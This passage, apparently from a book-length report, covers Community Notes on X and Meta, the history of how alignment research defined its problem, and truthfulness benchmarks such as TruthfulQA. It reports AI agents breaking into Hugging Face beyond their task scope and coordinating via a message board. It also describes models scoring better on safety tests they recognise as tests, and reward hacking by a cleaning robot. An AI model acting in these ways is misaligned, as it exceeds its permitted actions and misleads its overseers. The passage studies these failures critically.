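Wojcik and colleagues warned from the start that, in an extreme case, this might leave the system finding good notes only on trivial topics, although they had seen good ones on politics and health. Later evidence is mixed. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, the post with the most proposed notes was Donald Trump's police mugshot from August 2023, captioned "Election Interference". None of its 90 notes reached Helpful status. But the caption is closer to an opinion than a factual claim, so it may not have needed a note.

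The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied misleading posts about the 2024 election for which an accurate note had been proposed. X never showed the note in 74% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that notes fail more often on divisive subjects, since about 86% of all posts with a proposed note never display one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) provide better evidence, finding that accurate notes were less likely to reach Helpful status the more polarising the subject was.

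Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard looked for notes on false election claims on X, including some that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted. It found no notes on 93.1% of the claims, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether notes were missing because contributors disagreed, ran out of time or never wrote any.

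A determined group can also prevent agreement. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned Helpful status within about three hours. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later it lost that status. Other ratings may have caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, even a small share of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

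Opponents can also agree on something false. The Oversight Board points out that X's formula places everyone on a single line, which may have little to do with the conflict that matters. In a country where contributors mainly disagree about a football star, the software could treat the player's fans and critics as the two sides. If both groups shared a prejudice against an ethnic minority, a misleading note about that minority could pass easily.

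Requiring agreement is probably one reason displayed notes are so accurate, and a wrong note shown to millions of people would do real harm. But showing no note can also do harm, particularly if readers take its absence as a sign that a post is true, as they may when a post lacks a fact-checker's label.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers connect AI programs that propose notes. People still do all the rating. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X's own model, Grok, drafts these notes and contributors refine them through ratings and suggestions.

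Li and Bakker built one of these AI writers and ran it for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while raters on the right scored the two almost the same. Raters thought the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources.

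Yet only 13% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, people had written about two-thirds of their notes before the AI notes appeared. A typical AI note collected 22 ratings and a typical human note 51. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

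X's own AI writer has done better. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 52% of all Helpful notes while using 22% of the ratings. AI wrote all the notes on 42% of the posts that had a Helpful note. By September, the number of Helpful notes per day had risen by 86% in a year, partly because of AI writers.

However, they have not produced more raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. Contributors and bots submitted 59% more notes, but ratings per note fell by 35%, so total ratings rose by only about 3%. AI can draft as many notes as needed, but the system still depends on how much time people spend rating them.

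X therefore limits how many notes a bot may publish each day according to its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by its total. A bot with 15 Helpful notes and 5 Not Helpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. At 20% it may publish 500. X's own note-writing bot uses one model to choose posts where a note is likely to succeed and another to delete notes likely to fail.

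This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time, but it makes agreement the target. A bot gets no credit for an accurate note that half the raters will reject, so it has an incentive to leave the most divisive falsehoods alone. By Goodhart's law, the share of Helpful notes should become a poorer guide to how well the system deals with deception as more writers try to raise it.

The arrangement also gives X a larger role than the original idea suggested. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built a bot to check claims about the midterms, reports that X runs the six dominant AI writers (DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). Although X has published its writer's code, and the writer has to follow the same rules as any other bot, X now drafts about half of the notes that people see on its platform.

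### Why Meta ended fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would end its American fact-checking programme and introduce community notes. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. He also called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech.

Trump was due to take office thirteen days later. He had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump answered, "Probably." Alexios Mantzarlis of the news site Indicator, who used to run the international network of fact-checkers, calls the decision a "sop to the Trump administration". Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, but the timing strongly suggests that politics played a part.

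The charge of bias is difficult to settle by counting flagged posts. Renault and colleagues (2025) found that X's contributors also flagged posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. As with Facebook's misinformation detector, the difference could reflect bias, or one party's supporters may share more false claims.

Researchers came under the same political pressure. From 2023, Republicans in Congress investigated academics who studied false claims about elections and vaccines, and accused them of helping the government censor conservatives. Real contacts between officials and platforms made the accusation more credible. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19. By then the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading research group where DiResta had worked, had lost most of its staff.

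In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds much American university research, began canceling grants for work on misinformation. It said it would not support research that could be used to infringe on protected speech. The cancellations, which came after Meta's announcement, left fewer independent researchers to study the results.

### What Meta's notes cover

Meta built its system on X's public algorithm, and changed both who judges posts and what happens to the posts they flag. Unlike a fact-checker's false rating, a note does not reduce a post's reach or lead to penalties for the account. The new method of judging did not require this change, since Meta could have applied the same penalties to posts with notes. The company still deletes misinformation that could contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, according to its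 page *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026.

In September 2026 Meta reported that the programme had 1.4 million contributors and had published more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million Americans had seen one in July. It also said it was adding about twice as many notes a day as fact-checkers had added labels. Mündges (2026) objects in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these numbers are weak evidence of whether the notes work. Fifty thousand notes is about one for every 28 contributors, and a count of people who saw a note does not show how many saw the false claim first.

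The notes also cover different claims from those that professional fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. AFP's choices are an imperfect guide to what needs correcting, and Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's. Still, a doubling in the number of notes is a poor measure of progress against false claims when 97% of the posts that professionals thought worth checking have no note.

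For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms and sorted them with the help of an AI model. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had not let its fact-checkers rate. But many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Mantzarlis had to gather the notes day by day because Meta publishes only the Helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. X also releases rejected notes and individual ratings. Without similar data from Meta, outsiders cannot tell which corrections its contributors proposed but failed to agree on.

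Meta is now testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where it still pays fact-checkers. The Oversight Board has asked it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Board is concerned about harm, but also that volunteers will have fewer reliable articles to link to if Meta stops paying fact-checkers, especially in countries with little independent press. On X, about one note in twenty cites a professional fact-check, and the share is higher on sensitive subjects.

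## How alignment research defined its problem, 2016 to today

A company that builds an AI system can change it when it misbehaves, whereas Facebook and X can't retrain the people who lie on their platforms. This has encouraged researchers to treat AI safety as a problem inside the system, where they can run experiments and try to correct faults through training. Their critics think much of the danger comes from how people and institutions use AI.

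### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought such extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, looked instead for problems that were "ready for experimentation today".

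"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covers only accidents, in which a designer has a certain task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. The paper supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treats these as separate subjects.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a side effect). If it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it might disable its own camera or cover the mess up (reward hacking). People can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional guidance to throw away sweet wrappers but not phones (scalable oversight). While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits that were safe in an office could be dangerous in a factory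 (distributional shift).

Turning these worries into mathematics was difficult. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then try to stop anyone else from moving things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Another idea was to limit the robot's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it could choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot little influence, because it can only press the button or not.

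Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding harm to others. They acknowledged that they had chosen a smaller problem, and they did not claim that solving it would make AI good for society.

A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and "systemic safety" to the list, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Systemic safety covers the setting around an AI system, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original problems with real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks missed.

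### An AI that tries to help

The phrase "AI alignment" also appeared around 2016, according to *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026). The researchers who first used it feared that advanced AI might take control away from people. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, proposed a narrow definition: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants.

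Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to buy fruit she likes, and it buys apples because it has wrongly inferred that she likes them. By Christiano's definition, the assistant is aligned but has made a mistake. Better information would make it more useful without making it more aligned. The definition also leaves out what people ought to want, so an aligned AI could do harm because its operator asked it to. Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise, since it is unclear what it means for software to "try".

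Christiano left these matters out because he thought they were less urgent and would need different techniques. An AI that is trying to help can still make serious mistakes, but it should also help people notice and correct them, whereas an AI with some other goal might resist correction.

An early objection was that this boundary excludes two equally urgent problems: helping people work out their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation. An AI sincerely trying to help could still give its user a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Christiano preferred to study such problems separately, but he conceded that a definition should not settle which of them matters most. That concession matters for deception because an AI could meet his definition and still leave its users with false beliefs.

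Many people now use the word more broadly. Jha and colleagues sort its meanings into three ideals.

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | What it has to be aligned with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | An AI's measurable behaviour | Its developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI in realistic use | An outside standard, such as fairness |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced AI | Goals that do not involve a takeover |

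A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, is reliable at its task, but it is not socially judicious if it makes users addicted or more polarised.

Jha and colleagues argue that work towards one ideal can set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps its readers but may also make the model more capable of evading oversight. Training it not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them. They suggest measuring how often improvements in accuracy set back another ideal, but have not done so. They also accept that some work, such as filtering a model's training data, can serve several ideals at once.

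### The fear of "inoffensive" AI

By 2022 companies were using alignment methods to improve commercial products. In its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI said that models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers were "not aligned with their users".

Later that year Christiano warned that companies might use alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems". He worried that the public, rather than researchers, might mistake this small part of the problem for all of it, and that people who found the systems frustrating might turn against alignment as a whole.

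Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the warning but objected to treating the prevention of an AI catastrophe as separate from present-day problems. He wrote that harms short of human extinction matter in themselves, and that working on them teaches useful methods. To improve a recommendation system, for example, engineers have to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want. He also argued that people who work on bias or misinformation ought to be allies, but several he had spoken to felt that safety researchers dismissed them. Casper thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that this neglect was a bigger cause of backlash than inoffensive chatbots, though the only evidence he gave was those conversations.

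Christiano replied that he agreed with Casper's main claims but doubted that his own research would help with most present-day problems. The maker of a self-driving car can find out whether there was a pedestrian in the road and correct the software. Christiano was working on cases where people can't check the answer, so an AI might learn to report what a person would say instead of what is true. He thought that judging this research by its value to carmakers would push it in the wrong direction. Casper answered that a tool for finding hidden faults in one kind of system should also work on others.

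Christiano's example is a problem of deception, and it is harder than any that Facebook's fact-checkers faced because they could usually check a claim against evidence independent of the person making it.

### What a developer can do that a platform can't

An AI developer can retrain a model that makes false statements, but a moderator who deletes a false post does not change its author or readers. One round of training can alter the answers that millions of people receive, whereas a platform that wants its users to be more careful has to persuade them one at a time. A developer can also ask a model the same question thousands of times in slightly different words and examine the calculations inside it, which no platform can do to its users. Retraining a model does not silence anyone the way deleting a post does, although it may limit what users can learn.

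If the fault is in the model, training acts on the cause of the harm, as Sarewitz and Nelson's rules require. A narrow task also helps because a team can finish it and check the result. For example, the team can test whether a robot still covers up messes in a hundred different rooms, but it has no comparable test for whether the robot is good for society.

A recent case supports this approach. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR called this a "misalignment incident", according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026). One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Nobody had asked for the attack, so better rules for users would not have prevented it,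 though better training might have.

But Großmann cites proofs that no general procedure can certify a sufficiently powerful system as aligned for every possible input. These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that real systems often fail, and he accepts that developers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. He adds that even rare failures matter at scale. A system that fails once in a million requests and receives a billion a day fails 1,000 times a day. People are happy with spam filters, which have no guarantee either, but a missed advertisement does much less damage than a break-in.

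Tests can also mislead, because a model may learn to do well on a safety test without becoming safer, much as spammers learned to get past Graham's filter. Großmann describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. This suggests that when a model recognises a test, its score can overstate how safe it is.

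The Hugging Face case also had causes outside any single model. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a message board. If the agents had been isolated, none could have pointed to what its peers were doing.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long studied accidents in which every part worked as specified. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to learn from those engineers. Their title refers to Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Weinberg had praised Nader for seeing that safer cars would save lives faster than better drivers would. Kroll and colleagues credit him with almost the opposite lesson, that car safety is a complex problem with no single solution. Both accounts are partly true, since the cars did become safer, but regulators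 had to set the standards.

In one of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. It worked differently in the MAX, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. A series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's score on an alignment or fairness benchmark as proof of safety. They consider alignment and fairness necessary for safety but not sufficient.

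*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, and makes a related distinction between reliability and safety. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. A very accurate face-recognition system can still be dangerous, because it can help a government persecute a minority. Dobbe objects that the report defines safety mainly in terms of harmful outputs, which directs attention to the model and away from user training, working procedures and bans.

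He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge a system's safety without knowing where and how people will use it. This goes further than his argument supports. If a good aviation system can safely use unreliable forecasts, a good hospital system might safely use a general-purpose model. He is more modest in his practical advice, which is that a simpler, specialised model may be better for many critical jobs.

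### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same reasoning to deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They pointed out that the text of a phishing email is ordinary. It may say that a deadline is urgent and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to make it refuse to write emails at all.

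Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about disinformation. As Allen and colleagues found with vaccines, accurate stories can mislead more people than false ones. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommended putting most defences outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still thought models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

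Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly allowed for this, saying that their argument applied less strongly to accidents and reward hacking and that aligning models was still useful.

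The phishing example has also become less convincing as AI systems have begun to carry out whole tasks. If a criminal asks an agent to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent has all the context it needs to refuse. A careful criminal could still split the work between several agents so that each request looked harmless.

This is consistent with Christiano's definition, under which an AI that writes a phishing email for a criminal is aligned because it is doing what its operator wants. His definition and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concern different dangers, and a company needs defences against both. It would be a mistake to offer progress on one as an answer to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this mistake was tempting because it would be "convenient for everyone" if safety were a property of models. Companies could then tell whether a product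 was ready for release, researchers could use the methods they already had, and it would be much clearer who was liable when something went wrong.

### Whose safety?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued more broadly in 2024 that no technical advance in safety or alignment is helpful in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. A method that makes AI more obedient helps companies release products sooner, and it would also help a government censor its citizens. Critch advised researchers to think through how people were likely to use their ideas, but he offered no simple rule for choosing safe research.

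Some readers replied that an AI nobody controls is a different failure from an obedient AI in the wrong hands, and may be worth preventing even if the other danger remains. This is a fair defence of studying alignment separately, but it depends on which danger is larger, and that is partly a judgement about politics and business.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, the philosopher Lazar and the sociologist Nelson (2023) asked who was making such judgements. They observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Governments were also turning to the field for answers, and Britain had just put £100 million into a task force. Lazar and Nelson thought the field's technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and argued that "only a sociotechnical approach"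 could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

Großmann adds that AI systems that behave well individually may not behave well as a group. In one study he cites, researchers built organisations out of AI agents whose models had been trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its AI should act. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. His main worry is that people will put off other measures while they wait for someone to solve alignment. He quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants all AI development to stop until that happens. A worldwide halt would take an enormous political effort, so the institute is hardly relying on a technical fix in the meantime,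 but it treats alignment as something that researchers can finish.

Using separate words for the field and the task would reduce the confusion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation would then belong to the field and compete for attention on its merits. This definition is too broad to help a researcher choose specific tasks, but it doesn't need to, because alignment, in Christiano's sense, can be one task within the field.

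The two sides have also tried to work together. In November 2023, safety researchers met at Stanford with people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) found considerable overlap between the groups' aims and suggested joint projects.

### What researchers study and what they measure

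Even researchers who take an interest in society often don't specify what they want from an AI system. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) started with 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the main archive of research on language and computing. A keyword search cut these to 1,089 papers, and topic-grouping software cut them to 790. Three people then read the titles and abstracts, judged that 497 papers were about alignment, and kept the 281 that dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus. Software sorted these by the words in their abstracts.

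| How the papers frame alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning and optimising human preferences | 75 |
| Values, morals and culture | 66 |
| Bias and fairness | 45 |
| Safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Personalisation | 25 |
| Transfer between languages | 21 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 17 |

The three readers also noted what each paper was trying to align. They most often chose the label "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not make this clear. Some of those papers may have been clearer in the full text, but Dönmez and Falenska found similar problems when they closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture. Researchers often wrote about "human values" when they only had people's ratings of different answers. Such ratings are a proxy, and the people who gave them may not represent those who will use the system. Dönmez and Falenska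 advise researchers who have only measured preferences not to call them values unless they can justify it.

The survey covers only English-language papers from one academic community. It probably misses much of the research on AI takeover, which often appears on internet forums or company websites. Only 17 of the 281 papers (6%) were mainly about factual accuracy and consistency, although researchers elsewhere have built well-known benchmarks for truthfulness.

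Safety tests have a similar gap. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides them into three layers. For false claims, a first-layer test might count how often a model makes them, a second-layer test would examine whether users come to believe them, and a third-layer test would look for effects on society, such as less trust in accurate news. The researchers collected the tests available in 2023 and found few from the second and third layers, so most tests measured what a model produced and very few measured its effect on people's beliefs. About 75% of all the tests covered only text, four covered audio and none covered video.

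In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only the developers knew where their data came from or what they paid their moderators.

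Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of power because these depend on how people use a model. That was a sensible limit for a study of developers' reports, but it means a developer could do well on all seven subjects without anyone having checked whether its model misleads the public.

### Who chooses the problems

Developers told Reuel and colleagues that they gave such reporting low priority unless it helped sell a product or the law required it. Employers can also influence research more directly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble with this review might avoid a project. A former OpenAI researcher said the company had "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's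 benefits than for discussion of its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and concern a single company, but the incentive they describe is common. Facebook's engineers also knew that managers might reject a change that reduced engagement.

Independent groups depend on a small number of donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and counts human extinction among its main concerns.

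A funder can also narrow a subject without changing its definition. *AI alignment topics*, Christiano's undated note to applicants, defined alignment as building AI that will "robustly advance human interests", which is much wider than his 2018 definition. But the funding was only for work on existential risk, and he warned of "a bias towards topics that I consider important". Because he was open about these limits, an applicant who worked on misinformation would have known to look elsewhere.

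New researchers pick up these priorities in training. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the beginners tend to learn whatever their mentors study. The publication Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Two academics offered a simpler explanation for its popularity, citing free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

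Much of the research might not exist without private money, because government agencies showed little interest in alignment and for years most academics regarded it as a fringe subject. The donors may have chosen well. But when the same few people set the priorities, train the newcomers and judge the results, they are less likely to notice what their definition leaves out.

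## Truthfulness and deception as scores, 2021 to today

Researchers who want AI systems not to mislead people have to decide what to measure. Two papers from the autumn of 2021, both co-written by Owain Evans of Oxford University, took very different approaches. "Truthful AI" proposed rules for what AI systems may say and institutions to enforce them. "TruthfulQA" introduced a test of 817 questions that scores how truthfully a model answers.

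### Rules for what an AI may say

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worried that a system trained to make sales could tell personalised lies to millions of people, even if nobody intended it to. People who lie risk prosecution or dismissal, but these penalties do not work on software, so the researchers wanted separate, stricter rules for AI.

"Truthful AI" (2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system says only what is true, while an honest one says only what it believes. The paper prefers to start with truthfulness, because outsiders can check a statement against the world without working out what it means for software to "believe" something. Honesty also has a loophole, which the paper calls "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for saying that a product is safe, the system may come to believe it, and would then pass any honesty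 check even if the product were unsafe.

No system can always be right, so Evans and colleagues proposed banning "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess whole systems, and adjudicators would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged.

The researchers rejected a rule covering only damaging falsehoods, because an adjudicator would have to trace what happened after each statement. Their standard therefore concerns what a system says rather than what its listeners come to believe. That makes it easier to enforce, but a true statement can still mislead. An AI that repeated the headline about the healthy doctor who died after a Covid vaccination would not have told a falsehood.

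Evans and colleagues saw a danger in their own plan, since any method of judging truth makes mistakes and politicians who gained control of the adjudicators could use them for censorship or propaganda. They recommend acting only against egregious untruths, letting AI systems propose unusual theories, and not binding adjudicators too closely to their earlier rulings. Facebook's reversal over the origin of Covid-19 shows why adjudicators need to be able to change their minds.

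### 817 questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a test that any laboratory could run. Its questions cover things people often get wrong, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. A language model is trained to predict text that people have written, so a popular superstition may be the most likely answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans called such answers "imitative falsehoods".

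The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, scored 94%. Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. But larger models did better than smaller ones on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

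The questions were also unusually hard for GPT-3. The researchers selected 437 of them by testing candidates on its largest version and discarding those it consistently got right. The 58% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 answered truthfully in ordinary use, and it doesn't measure current models.

The scoring rule counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. Quoting only the 58% leaves out whether the answers were informative.

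Lin and colleagues decided which of the benchmark's answers were true and gave a source for each, often a Wikipedia page. There were no adjudicators to hear challenges. Two outsiders who checked samples disagreed with 6–7% of the answers, though the researchers suspect the outsiders were wrong in some of these cases. The answers are accurate enough to compare models on whether a broken mirror brings bad luck, but the same procedure would have failed on the origin of Covid-19 in early 2021.

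### Scores that rise with general ability

Three years later, larger models were doing better on TruthfulQA than smaller ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

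| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

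A higher score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models behaved less safely. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the two main American university entrance exams is 81.5%. TruthfulQA's correlation with the computing power used in training was higher, at 83%.

A company could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety without having worked on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Companies can also use a benchmark this way against its designers' wishes. The bias benchmark BBQ includes easy questions that its designers meant only as a comparison for the real test, but Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a measure of safety.

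A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. GPT-3 generated the claim that coughing could help stop a heart attack, and a model that no longer does so is safer for its users, whatever the reason. But if ordinary progress will fix a fault, safety researchers would do better to work on faults that it will not fix. The correlations were also measured across both very small and large models, which tends to raise them. They might be weaker among the leading models of a single year.

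Two measures of the same property can give different results. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. If one model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, and another is 90% confident and gets 90% right, both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. The second model scores better because it knows more. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A developer who wanted to show that a new, more accurate model was also more candid about its uncertainty could choose to report the Brier score.

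### Why models guess

Models often make up an answer when they do not know one, which is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Anyone with a model that never produced false statements could use it to tell true statements from false ones, by checking which ones it was likely to produce. But birthdays follow no pattern, so practice doesn't help anyone judge whether a stranger was born on 7 March. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong after its initial training.

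Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A wrong answer loses no points on these tests, so guessing is always worthwhile.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits ignorance scores 60. On average, the model that always guesses scores 64 and ranks higher, despite giving 36 false answers.

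Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess made with 10% confidence has an expected score of 0.1 when errors carry no penalty, but 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 under this rule. In the example above, the cautious model would still score 60, while the guessing model would fall to −44.

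The researchers want this rule in the main benchmarks, and do not think adding more hallucination tests would be enough. A developer can stop a model from starting every reply with "Certainly" by testing for that one habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every other test. The researchers call their remedy "socio-technical" because the people who run influential leaderboards would have to adopt it.

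Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error would do, but that the harm depends on who is asking and why. A wrong answer about a child's dose of medicine does more harm than one in a pub quiz. They propose stating the threshold in the question. It may still be wrong, but people can see it and object. Abebe and colleagues claimed the same advantage for writing a vague aim down as mathematics.

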